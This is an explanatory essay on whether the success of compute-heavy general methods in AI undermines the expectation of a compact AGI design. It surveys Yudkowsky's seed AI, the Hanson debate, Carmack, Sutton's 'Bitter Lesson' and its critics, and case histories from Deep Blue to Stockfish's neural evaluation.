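# Does the success of compute-heavy general methods count against a compact design for AGI?

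## The expectation of a compact artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a computer system that can learn and carry out any intellectual task that people can. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a collection of papers on how to build such a system, uses this term instead of "human-level intelligence", partly because human ability varies so much from task to task that nobody can say exactly where the human level lies, and partly to avoid implying that the system has to copy the brain.

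People who work on AGI have long disagreed about how large it would be. Some expected a compact design, meaning a fairly small program built on the right ideas. The most general systems that companies have built since then look different at first sight. They use general methods, run on enormous numbers of chips. These methods are procedures, such as learning and search, that work across many tasks and improve with more computing power. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that such methods win in the long run. Whether this record counts against a compact design depends largely on what its proponents claimed, and their claims differed.

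A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units, loosely modeled on nerve cells. The strengths of the connections between units are the network's parameters, or weights. Training sets these parameters. A separate program runs the network on examples, measures its error, and repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. Search means working through possible moves or solutions and keeping the best, as the computer Deep Blue did in chess. In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against itself. Compute is the amount of arithmetic all this takes, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication.

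### Seed AI and the plan to build one

The best-known case for a compact AGI comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he co-founded in 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their goal was a "seed AI", which Yudkowsky described in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* as an AI that "can understand and rewrite its own source code". He added recursive self-improvement to the definition in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*.

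In this scenario, programmers write a first version, the seed, that falls well short of human ability but is good enough at programming to improve itself. Each improvement makes it a better programmer, so the next improvement is larger or comes sooner, and the cycle continues until the system far exceeds the people who started it. The programmers have to write only the seed, and the system produces the rest of the eventual mind, including most of its knowledge and perhaps most of its design.

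In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) treated a seed AI as the route from the technology of that year to a smarter-than-human intelligence. In July 2001, the Singularity Institute launched Flare, an open-source programming language, with the demands of seed AI in mind, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a blog's copy of an old encyclopedia article. It later let Flare lapse to concentrate on "Friendly AI", the problem of giving such a system benevolent goals. By 2006 the Institute was asking for money on its website to create a recursively self-improving AI, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective essay on predictions from this period.

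The plan was conditional, at least in some accounts. A commenter writing as a member of the Institute under Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* said it intended to find out whether Friendly AI was viable and, if so, to create one. The ambition lasted for some years. Interview notes from Open Philanthropy (2011) record that Yudkowsky was going to a conference to make the contacts he would need for a Friendly AI team "down the line". LessWrong's *Seed AI* lists two other groups with the same goal, OpenCog and Adaptive AI.

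A small charity can sensibly plan to build an AGI only if the missing part of AGI is small, so such a plan depends on the expectation that AGI will be compact.

### Ten insights and a desktop computer

Yudkowsky gave rough numbers for the expectation in a long argument with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts from late 2008, the transcript of a live debate in 2011, and some later writing. "Foom" was their word for a very fast, local burst of self-improvement. In the live debate, Yudkowsky called the scenario he usually pictured "a brain in a box in a basement" (page 436). In this scenario, a programming team much like the AGI teams of the day finds some deep new insights, combines them with what others have published, and goes to its basement to build an AI that can reprogram itself.

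On page 445, Yudkowsky says the team would need "about ten" insights, definitely not one or a thousand, and probably not a hundred. His example of one such insight was Judea Pearl's work on probabilistic reasoning, which he counted as a single insight into the nature of causality. He had read a large encyclopedia of cognitive science, compared what the field seemed to understand with what it did not, and asked how many more advances of Pearl's size would close the gap. He presented the number as his sense of the matter rather than a measurement.

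He offered one supporting argument, from biology. He estimated that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, at least 90% of it junk, and that about thirty thousand genes have to specify the whole body. From this he concluded that the brain's design is not very complicated compared with Windows Vista, and that it can hardly depend on a thousand separate deep mathematical discoveries.

Yudkowsky gives a second number on page 450, where he says that "you just need one or two" architectural insights. Hanson had just said that a box in a basement would need a whole pile of powerful design advantages to outcompete the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that one or two might be enough for that, and pointed to the head start that humans got over other species. "About ten" is instead his estimate of how far the field of 2011 was from a working AGI, though readers sometimes treat "one or two"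 as a lower version of it.

The hardware estimate is older and comes from a casual comment in 2008 (pages 256 and 257 of the volume). In it, Yudkowsky discussed a calculation by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had predicted in 1988 that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky suspected that Moravec had overestimated the computing power needed. He thought one could build a mind of roughly human ability on a desktop computer of 2008, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996", and that a superintelligent designer could manage with substantially less. He called this "a very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it". AI developers went on to use far more hardware, but his claim was about what is possible, not what they would do.

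Yudkowsky's reasoning began with the slowness of neurons. A neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, so any mental act that takes a second has to finish in about a hundred consecutive steps. A 2008 processor ran at two billion cycles a second, twenty million times as many. Yudkowsky guessed that the brain's massive parallelism was mostly a way to make up for this slowness, by looking up stored answers where a faster machine would calculate them. If so, a well-designed program could manage with far less total arithmetic. Elsewhere in the same debate he allowed for more hardware but claimed greater speed, saying that a midsize cluster of computers, correctly programmed, could do high-grade thinking much faster than a person.

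Yudkowsky also thought that extra compute was a poor substitute for ideas, because a crude algorithm needs exponentially more compute for each equal step of improvement and a better one does not. He contrasted Deep Blue, which searched the raw tree of chess moves, with its opponent Garry Kasparov, who searched what Yudkowsky called the compressed regularities of chess. He did not rule out that a large agency would develop AI on huge amounts of hardware from the beginning, but he found the case awkward to analyse because he expected AI "to be mostly about algorithms".

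Hanson disagreed with nearly all of this. He separated a mind's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the mass of knowledge, routines and strategies, and he thought content mattered far more. On page 446 he compares a mind to New York. A planner could lay out a city in the desert with better-placed roads and pipes, but hardly anyone would move there, because a city's strength lies in the many people already doing specific things in it. Earlier in the volume he argues that most tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate slowly in a large community of makers and users.

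### How far the proponents disagreed

A few years earlier, Yudkowsky had rejected the idea that intelligence has a simple secret. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) called intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He blamed the past failures of AI on what he called physics envy, the hope of finding one underlying process that would explain everything, as a single equation can in physics. He argued that researchers had fastened on one feature of the mind after another (logic, parallelism, fuzziness) and declared each of them the key.

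Yudkowsky gave Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO as an example of the damage. It used rules of thumb that could modify themselves, and Yudkowsky thought its results were remarkable. Yet almost nobody reused its methods, apparently not even Lenat in his next project. Yudkowsky thought this was because the field had treated EURISKO as a failed theory of intelligence, when it could have kept the program's techniques as parts for something bigger. He made a similar criticism of neural networks. He granted that one could train them on many sorts of problem if the problem was easy enough for the available computing power, but he did not regard a stand-alone algorithm as a mind or a substitute for one.

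The paper proposes a "supersystem" rather than a single principle, with five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The levels depend on each other, so the system does not work at all if one is removed. A seed AI could begin with crude versions of all these parts and use its own weak intelligence to improve them. But he warned that "primitive does not mean architecturally simple" and that even the crude version might need a tremendous amount of functional complexity, so the paper's seed is small only compared with the mind that grows from it.

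These arguments used the word "complex" loosely. The 2002 paper opens by noting that anatomists distinguish 52 areas in each half of the human cerebral cortex, then immediately denies that intelligence rests on a simple principle. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky cited the same 52 areas to argue that the brain "just doesn't really look all that complicated". Both comments can be fair, since 52 parts is a lot for a theory in physics but very few for an operating system. Yudkowsky had also changed his mind about other things between 2002 and 2011, and he later qualified his support for the 2002 theory on his website.

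His expectations about resources had changed too. In *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1999) said that besides designing a seed AI, he had to make sure there was "an Internet capable of running it" and a community of programmers capable of coding it, which is far more than a desktop and a basement.

Other people at the Institute treated the question as open. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár asked how far efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple general principles, as in physics, and suggested that the answer could narrow forecasts of AI development. According to *The Structure of Intelligence*, many cognitive scientists had already rejected the idea of such principles and saw the mind as a hodge-podge of special-purpose algorithms with no overall plan, the view that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky set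 out in *Society of Mind* (1986).

John Carmack also expects AGI to be compact, but he shares almost none of the rest of Yudkowsky's picture. Carmack, the programmer known for the game Doom, left Meta to work on AGI at his own company, Keen Technologies. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, he predicts that the source code for AGI will be "a few tens of thousands of lines", which one person could write, whereas the Chrome browser has 20 to 30 million by his count. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *John Carmack*, he bets that fewer than six key insights are missing and that each would probably fit on the back of an envelope.

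Carmack's main argument is again biological. He says that all of a person's DNA comes to less than a gigabyte, and the part that specifies the brain to perhaps 40 megabytes, "not tightly coded". At 40 characters to a line, 40 megabytes is about a million lines of code. Getting from there to tens of thousands of lines depends on how loosely the DNA is coded, and Carmack gives no figure for that. He also argues, more directly, that engineers have already built short programs that do a great deal, since the core programs behind well-known AI systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator, run to thousands of lines each.

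Carmack, however, always expected AGI to need a lot of computation. He told Dallas Innovates that the brain is a simple program "exploited at massive scale", and on the podcast he said his half-dozen insights would produce an AGI only when combined with large numbers of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) and the data everyone can now access. He also rejects the sudden takeoff that made compactness so important to Yudkowsky. He has continued his research, and Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) presents his work on a robot that plays a real Atari console through a camera and a mechanical joystick. Others still defend a simple core on different grounds. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, for example, argues from neuroscience.

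### Five senses of "compact"

These claims are about different quantities. An AGI design could be small in at least five ways. For each, the table gives what one would count or check and a relevant claim from the people above.

| Sense of "compact" | What one would count or check | A claim that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Short code | Lines or bytes of program that people write | Carmack: a few tens of thousands of lines |
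| Small memory | Bytes of parameters and stored knowledge in the working system | Hanson, against: a capable mind needs a vast mass of content |
| Little compute | FLOP to train the system, or FLOP per second to run it | Yudkowsky: a desktop computer of 2008, perhaps of 1996 |
| Few key ideas | Major insights that the field still lacks | Yudkowsky: about ten; Carmack: fewer than six |
| Understood working | Whether the designers can explain why the system does what it does | Yudkowsky: a "carefully programmed" intelligence explosion |

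The mathematical counterpart of short code is low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity, or description length, of a pattern is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. *Complexity and Intelligence* points out that this has little to do with the everyday idea of complexity as a huge machine full of gears. The definition also allows the program unlimited working memory and running time, so a proof that some short program is intelligent would leave open whether any computer could ever run it. In practice, a program's length also depends on what is counted as part of it. Carmack counts only the core logic of GPT-3 and leaves out the large software framework under it. His count is a reasonable measure of how much code was new, but it understates how much the system needs.

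Whether the AI is compact in memory depends on its stage of development. Yudkowsky's AI in a basement starts with little knowledge, but in the 2011 debate it then absorbs large amounts of information from the Internet, so the finished mind might hold a great deal. He and Hanson disagreed more about how quickly a good architecture could let an empty mind acquire knowledge than about whether a powerful mind contains a lot of it.

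The compute needed to produce a mind is similarly distinct from the compute needed to run it. The desktop estimate is about running it. A mind that fits on a desktop might still come from a training process, or a search through possible designs, that used millions of times as much arithmetic. Yudkowsky did not expect that, because he expected people to write the design rather than search for it, but it is compatible with his estimate.

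Counting ideas is the loosest of the five measures. The total depends on how big an idea has to be to count, and Yudkowsky and Carmack count only the ideas still missing, so their numbers should shrink as the field advances even if the finished design is elaborate. A machine built on a few ideas can also be complicated. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives the example of a rocket, which engineers can steer with a handful of insights even though it is a complicated object. Inferring a small number of insights from a small genome has the same weakness, because it uses the length of a description to estimate the number of principles in it.

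Part of what people hoped for from a compact design was that they would understand it, which is a separate matter from its size. In the 2011 debate Yudkowsky joked that the Singularity Institute should have been called the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". An organisation that wants to give an AI benevolent goals has a strong interest in knowing how the AI works. But if a short program acquires its abilities through training, its programmers may understand every line they wrote and still be unable to say how the trained system does a particular task.

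GPT-3 scores very differently on these measures. Carmack says its core program is thousands of lines long and puts its parameters at 160 billion. If the program has 5,000 lines of 40 characters each, it takes up 200 kilobytes. At two bytes per parameter, a common way to store them, the trained network takes up 320 gigabytes, which is 1.6 million times as much and far more than the memory of any desktop computer of 2008. So GPT-3 easily meets the standard for short code but fails the one for small memory. It does fairly well on key ideas, if Carmack is right that the progress of the preceding decade came from "a handful of relatively simple ideas". As for understanding, the programmers wrote the training procedure but chose none of the 160 billion numbers it produced.

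Cyc, Lenat's project after EURISKO, is nearly the reverse. For decades its staff have entered facts about the world by hand, in a logical notation that a program can reason with. The company behind it now claims 25 million axioms. Cyc is therefore far from short, and it follows Hanson's emphasis on content about as literally as a program can. Yet a person can read any one of the axioms and check the chain of reasoning behind a conclusion.

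## The bitter lesson and how it is used against compact designs

Cyc belongs to symbolic AI, in which programs reason over facts and rules that people have written. Sutton spent his career on a rival approach, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, he says that "The Bitter Lesson" owed a good deal to the years of symbolic AI he had lived through.

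### Sutton's argument

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, starts from the fact that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. He treats this as a generalization of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. Yet most AI researchers have worked as if computing power were fixed. On a fixed computer, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program, so it makes sense within a single project, but less so over a slightly longer period. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, the same money buys four times as much computation by the end of a three-year project and about a thousand times as much after fifteen years. A method that can use the extra computation to get better results will probably overtake one that cannot, even if it started far behind.

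Sutton grants that researchers could in principle both build in human knowledge and make use of more computation. In practice, he says, time spent on one is time taken from the other, and people become attached to the approach they have invested in. Building in human knowledge also tends to complicate a program in ways that make it less able to benefit from more computation.

He illustrates this with computer chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and draws four observations from the history:

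1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even holds it back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning.

The lesson is "bitter" because the approach that wins is not the one the researchers wanted to win.

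Sutton closes with two lessons. The first is that general methods are very powerful if they keep improving as computation grows, and that search and learning seem to be the two that do so without limit. The second is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, other agents or symmetries. He argues that these are part of an endlessly complex outside world, and that people should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity. Meta-methods in this sense include a rule for adjusting a neural network's weights, but not a fact about horses.

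Hanson also put content first, but he expected many people and firms to accumulate it slowly, while Sutton wants the machine to find it for itself.

### The step from the essay to AGI

Sutton's essay does not discuss how large an AGI would be. Anyone who wants to use it against compact designs has to add a few steps, and the argument then runs roughly like this:

1. Built-in knowledge has lost to general methods that use more compute.
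2. A compact AGI would be a design of the losing kind, since it relies on its designers' insight where the winners rely on compute.
3. The pattern from chess, speech recognition and the other cases carries over to AGI.

If all of this is right, AGI will probably not come from a compact design. The weakest step in the argument is grouping compact designs with the methods that lost, because most of the programs that lost were not compact.

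### Cyc and the bulk of built-in knowledge

Knowledge that people write by hand takes up a lot of room. Lenat (1995) gives some samples of what Cyc's staff entered: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, although half a table is not a table. He mentions a million more like them. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, put the total at tens of millions, after four decades and 2,000 person-years of work. Liu, in *Cyc*, a critical history of the project, counts 30 million rules and a cost of 200 million dollars. That comes to less than seven dollars, or about eight minutes of work, per rule, so the project was expensive because there were so many rules. In 1986 Lenat had estimated that the job would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. The labor matched the doubled estimate,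 but the team wrote about sixty times as many rules as the doubled estimate.

An example from Lenat and Marcus shows why Cyc grew so large. Its staff would take a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and ask what a reader has to know to see that the head is the horse's. Horses have heads and barns do not. A horse also has only one head, keeps it for life and does not share it with another horse, and the head is about a tenth the size of the body. The staff generalized wherever they could. A single rule about the biological classification of species replaced roughly a hundred million separate statements that one kind of living thing is not another. Even with this effort to keep Cyc compact, they needed tens of millions of entries, which is decent evidence for Sutton's claim that the complexity of the world is endless.

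According to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a blog post that quotes Liu, Lenat's plan in 1984 was to enter only enough knowledge by hand to prime the system, which would then learn by reading and running its own experiments. He repeatedly predicted that this breakthrough was close, but it never came. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc is generally intelligent, though he also blames the company's secrecy, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge. Lenat and Marcus do not accept that the approach has lost. They want to combine it with large language models such as GPT-3, which learn to predict text, with Cyc contributing the checkable reasoning.

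Although Cyc is a large program, it needs little compute to run. Lenat and Marcus say it can answer an enormous range of common-sense questions almost instantly on an ordinary laptop. The systems Sutton praises are short programs that need a lot of compute.

Sutton's recommendation is therefore compact in at least one sense, since a learning algorithm can be very short. He describes the search-based approach that won at chess as "simpler" than its rivals. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled that AI researchers used to call search and learning "weak methods" because they used only general principles and lacked the power of human knowledge. He said the weak methods had "just totally won" and that he was pleased to see simple principles succeed.

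Sutton's current work points the same way. His research program, the Alberta Plan of 2022, has twelve steps, which is close to Yudkowsky's "about ten", although a step in a research plan is not the same as an insight. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that keep learning while they are in use. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, he describes some of the missing pieces. One is to give every weight in a network its own learning speed, which the system also learns, so that new examples do not wipe out old knowledge. Another is to keep adding new units with random weights and use training to find which are useful. The goal is a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, which Javed admits is impossible with current memory technology and hopes to reach in five to ten years. Such a system might be short in code and rest on few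 ideas, but its memory would be large.

Sutton does oppose using insight as a substitute for compute. His objection applies directly to Yudkowsky's desktop estimate, which relied on a better algorithm to reduce the arithmetic needed. It also applies to small memory, if the contents of minds are as complex as Sutton thinks, and to the hope of understanding a finished mind, since he tells researchers to stop looking for simple accounts of what is in it. It gives almost no reason to reject short code or a small number of key ideas.

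Even on compute, Sutton's view and the case for a compact design conflict only partly. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that "you need fancy algorithms", provided that they scale with computation. A clever algorithm that ran on a desktop and got steadily better on a larger machine would satisfy him. Yudkowsky's seed AI is also closer to a meta-method than Cyc is, because it is supposed to discover most of its knowledge. But in Yudkowsky's 2002 design, programmers were to write first versions of the senses and concepts, and Sutton would probably count much of that as building in what people have already discovered.

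### How much human design the winners contain

The claim that built-in knowledge has lost is better supported, but it needs qualifying. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay a week later in *A Better Lesson*. His main complaint was that the winning systems contain plenty of human ingenuity, which has only moved elsewhere.

Brooks's first example is the convolutional neural network, which produced the breakthroughs in labeling images. It applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, so it can recognize a cat in the top left corner after seeing cats only in the bottom right. People designed this into the network. Brooks thinks that making a network learn it from examples would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. He adds that people usually have to choose the network and training procedure for each problem, and that they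 label the training data with what they want the system to learn. Engineers also design special chips for particular kinds of network. He calls it "sleight of hand" to say that such systems succeed without human input.

Sutton had already conceded part of this when he wrote that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. Invariance means that some changes to the input leave the answer the same. That is a symmetry, and symmetries are on his list of things people should not build in, so his own example breaks his rule at least slightly. The rule makes more sense as a matter of degree. Convolution is one idea that applies to every image, while Cyc needs separate entries for heads, barns and peanut butter. Brooks shows that the winning methods depended on human design, but not that a large stock of hand-written facts can compete with them.

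*Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) argues that many advances were new structures that could make use of more compute. The plain networks of the 1990s could not have classified ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with any amount of computing power then available. Older language networks did far worse than transformers, the design behind GPT-3, even with substantially more compute and data. The essay argues that this is hard to fit into Sutton's scheme. It fits his later remark about fancy algorithms well enough, but then progress came from both compute and ideas, and a shortage of the right ideas could still be what holds AGI back.

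Large language models are the hardest case to classify. Sutton told Patel that they exploit enormous amounts of compute but also put "lots of human knowledge" into the system. The network learns this knowledge from text, whereas Cyc's staff typed it in, so it is not built in in the ordinary sense. But people wrote the text, and the more of it a network trains on, the better it does. Rogers (2026), in slides for a machine-learning conference, takes up Sutton's remark and asks whether these models succeed by not relying on human knowledge. She asks why, if compute were the whole solution, developers would also have to scale up the data and tune its mixture to suit the tests. Large language models, the most impressive products of scale, are therefore weaker evidence against relying on human knowledge than the game-playing programs that taught themselves.

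### Picking the winners after the event

Another worry is that Sutton's history may look so consistent because he chose the cases, and decided what counted as a general method, after he knew the results. The physicist Michael Nielsen raises versions of this worry in his notes on the essay. He points out that Sutton calls general methods "ultimately" the most effective but gives no date, so any victory for built-in knowledge can count as temporary. He also guesses that a modern-style self-taught program running on 1997 computers would have lost badly to Deep Blue.

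He also asks which problems belong in the sample. People use conventional programming for operating systems and pocket calculators, and nobody trains a network to replace them. In factoring large whole numbers, mathematical insight has contributed far more than faster chips. One could exclude these cases as not being AI problems, but if "AI" means the problems that human understanding has trouble with, its poor results on AI problems are hardly surprising.

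In Cyc, special-purpose reasoners built on human insight replaced a general method. Cyc originally had a general theorem prover, which searched for a chain of logical steps from the facts in Cyc to the answer. Search is one of the two methods that Sutton expects to scale without limit. Lenat noticed that over a million queries in a row had reached the theorem prover as a last resort, and that it had run out of time on all of them. This had been going on for decades, while computers became vastly faster. His team eventually switched the prover off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. The special-purpose reasoners, such as one for balancing chemical equations, did the work, and their number grew from 20 in 1989 to more than 1,100. A defender of Sutton can reply that this sort of search was never scalable, because the number of possible chains of reasoning grows too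 quickly. That is reasonable, but if people learn which methods scale only by watching them fail, the bitter lesson gives little guidance in advance.

His treatment of language models has the same difficulty. He calls them a positive example because they allowed computation to grow enormously, and a negative one because the supply of human text will eventually hold them back. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, and told Patel that this would be another instance of the bitter lesson. But if language models stay ahead, someone else can count that as a victory for scale.

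Still, hindsight does not explain the whole record. Sutton backed learning long before it was fashionable. He points to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by reinforcement and played at the level of the world's best, as the forerunner of AlphaGo, which later mastered Go with far more compute and a new kind of search. A method that people named early and that then improved as predicted is much better evidence than one they picked out afterwards.

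### Whether the pattern extends to AGI

Even a fair sample of past cases might not resemble AGI. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argued that the outcome depends on data as well as compute. Clark (2019), in *Import AI 143*, quotes his reply to Sutton, which starts from the bias-variance tradeoff. In the textbook version, the expected squared error of a learned model is the sum of three parts:

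error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is error from wrong assumptions in the model, variance is error from fitting the accidents of its particular training examples, and noise is whatever no model could predict. Built-in assumptions reduce variance but may add bias. More examples also reduce variance, so as data grows the assumptions become less useful, while any bias they added remains. Welling concludes that people need to impose little of their own knowledge when they have enough data, but have to use it to fill the gaps when they have too little. Machine Learning Street Talk's *#036*, a later podcast with him, gives a blunter summary of his view, that there is no generalization without some prior assumption.

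Board games suited Sutton's argument well because a program that plays against itself can produce as many games as its computer has time for, so compute turns directly into data. A robot in a kitchen cannot produce data this way, and neither can a program that has to learn how a particular company works. AGI has to cope with situations where compute can produce the data and situations where it cannot, so the record from games only partly applies to it.

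Welling's own example was the self-driving car, which he thought would need built-in knowledge of physics. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that the AI model of Waymo, a self-driving car company, has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, and may still drive in circles for no clear reason. Both sides can cite this as evidence. Learning from vast amounts of data did produce cars that drive themselves, but much of the data came from simulators. When the Sequoia Capital interviewers brought up simulation as a success, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulators and keep correcting them against the real world.

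Sutton proposes to solve the shortage of data with experience, since an agent that acts in the world and sees what happens never runs out of new examples. He thinks the agent should build its own model of how the world responds. Welling also said that AGI would need reinforcement learning with a model of the world, but the two differ over how much of that model people should supply. Sutton concedes that the field still lacks a convincing system that learns such a model and then plans with it, so his preferred route to AGI is unproven.

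The other condition is that compute keeps getting cheaper. Brooks objected in 2019 that Moore's law was slowing down, and noted that the computers in a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Nielsen agrees about the slowdown but guesses that computing power per dollar could still grow by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades, partly through specialized chips. If he is roughly right, the cause Sutton identified will continue for some time.

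Asked about the time after AGI, Sutton said that the bitter lesson is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not apply to the next 70 years. Patel had suggested that hand-crafted solutions might become worthwhile again once AGI exists, because there could then be millions of artificial researchers, and their number would grow with the supply of compute. Sutton did not find the idea very interesting, and he has not changed his mind about how to get to AGI.

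Patel's suggestion matters more for seed AI than for the question he was asking. Sutton's argument depends on compute growing exponentially while the supply of human insight does not. A program that could do useful research on its own design would turn extra compute into extra insight. Yudkowsky expected this to begin well before the program reached human ability. If it did, the past success of compute-heavy methods over those built on human insight would be a poor guide to later progress.

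## Case histories: chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision

Whether compute beat human insight depends on the details of Sutton's four cases, but his essay gives each only about a paragraph and no measurements. The details support him best in Go. The contest in speech recognition did not go quite as he describes.

### Deep Blue and the knowledge on its chips

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. It ran on 30 linked computers, each with 16 special chess chips, and examined about 200 million positions a second. Sutton attributes the result to "massive, deep search" and says it dismayed researchers who had tried to use a human understanding of the game.

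A program like Deep Blue tries each legal move, each reply to it, each answer to that reply, and so on. It cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores the position there with a formula called an evaluation function. It then works backward, assuming that each side picks its best move. Alpha-beta pruning saves much of the work because once the program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies to that move. The search lets the program look ahead, but the criteria for judging a position come from the evaluation function.

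Deep Blue combined a great deal of search with extensive built-in knowledge. Its evaluation function had about 8,000 features, and people chose most of them and set most of their weights by hand. Its designers wanted to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, plus terms for each known weakness of chess computers, and they treated the speed of the individual chip as secondary.

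The 1997 match does not show whether Deep Blue won because of faster search or added features, since IBM changed both. After an earlier version lost to Kasparov 4 to 2 in 1996, IBM roughly doubled the search speed and increased the number of features beyond about 6,400. The case for hardware is stronger over a longer period. In *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, Fogel, Hays and colleagues (2004) credit five decades of steady progress in computer chess mainly to faster machines and straightforward software optimization, and very little to anything one could call artificial intelligence.

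### AlphaZero and the conversion of Stockfish

Twenty years later, AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, did without the hand-written evaluation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) contrasts it with conventional programs, using the example of Stockfish, an open-source engine that had won the 2016 computer championship. Stockfish scored positions by features such as pawn structure, king safety and trapped pieces, and had many rules about which moves to examine more deeply. Conventional engines also use a library of openings and tables of perfect play for endgames with few pieces. AlphaZero used none of these. A single neural network guided its search by taking in the position and giving a probability for each move and an estimate of the result.

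AlphaZero's network started with random parameters and learned chess from 44 million games against itself. Training took nine hours but used 5,000 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks, plus 64 newer TPUs to adjust the parameters. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the other 72.

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 75%. AlphaZero's 64% score corresponds to a lead of about 100 points. Some people thought the conditions were unfair to Stockfish, which had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions and a fixed minute for each move. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that in a later match Stockfish had 44 processor cores, 32 gigabytes of memory and three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won that match too, with 155 wins and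 6 losses in 1,000 games, a lead of about 50 points.

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, but AlphaZero did far more arithmetic on each position, so its victory doesn't show that insight beat calculation. A first-generation TPU can do up to 92 trillion simple operations a second, so the four that AlphaZero played on allowed up to 4.6 billion for each position. Stockfish, on 64 threads, had perhaps two or three thousand processor cycles for each. AlphaZero's knowledge of chess was in its network, which took a lot of computation to run. Its play also improved more than Stockfish's when both had more time, which is the property that Sutton values most in a method.

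AlphaZero's designers still gave it some help. They supplied the rules, matched its network to the grid of the board, and encoded moves by how the pieces travel. When they replaced this encoding with a plain list of moves, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost the same. The same program also learned shogi (Japanese chess), where it beat the champion program Elmo by 90 games to 8 with two draws, although each game needed its own training run and its own network. AlphaZero's code was therefore more compact than that of the chess engines it beat, because one procedure replaced separate collections of rules for each game, but it needed much more compute.

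In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that could replace the engine's hand-written evaluation. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a test of 60,000 games between the two versions. The version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 Elo points. In a second test, with longer games and eight threads, the gain was 89 points. Because the rest of the engine, including the search, was the same and both versions ran on the same kind of hardware, these results are better evidence about learned and hand-written knowledge than a match between two entirely different programs.

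Human knowledge disappeared from Stockfish gradually. The network learned from the scores that a search of moderate depth gave to millions of positions. If these scores came from engines with hand-written evaluations, as the early ones generally did, the network learned some of the human knowledge in those evaluations. The developers also kept the hand-written function for a while. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* describes a patch that used the network when material was fairly balanced and the hand-written function otherwise, which gained another 20 points. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games against its predecessor as it lost. The hand-written function eventually fell about 250 points behind. The developers deleted it in August 2023, and Stockfish 16.1 was the first release to evaluate positions by neural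 network alone.

Sutton published his essay in March 2019, so he could not have picked this case after seeing the result. It supports him on evaluation but less on search, because Stockfish's search still contains many refinements specific to chess. According to the developers, Stockfish 18 still dominates engine tournaments and can examine over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. Its networks train on more than 100 billion positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. The developers have also added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, an idea familiar from chess teaching. So even in chess, built-in knowledge can still help a learned system, at least when compute during play is limited.

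### From hand-built Go programs to AlphaGo

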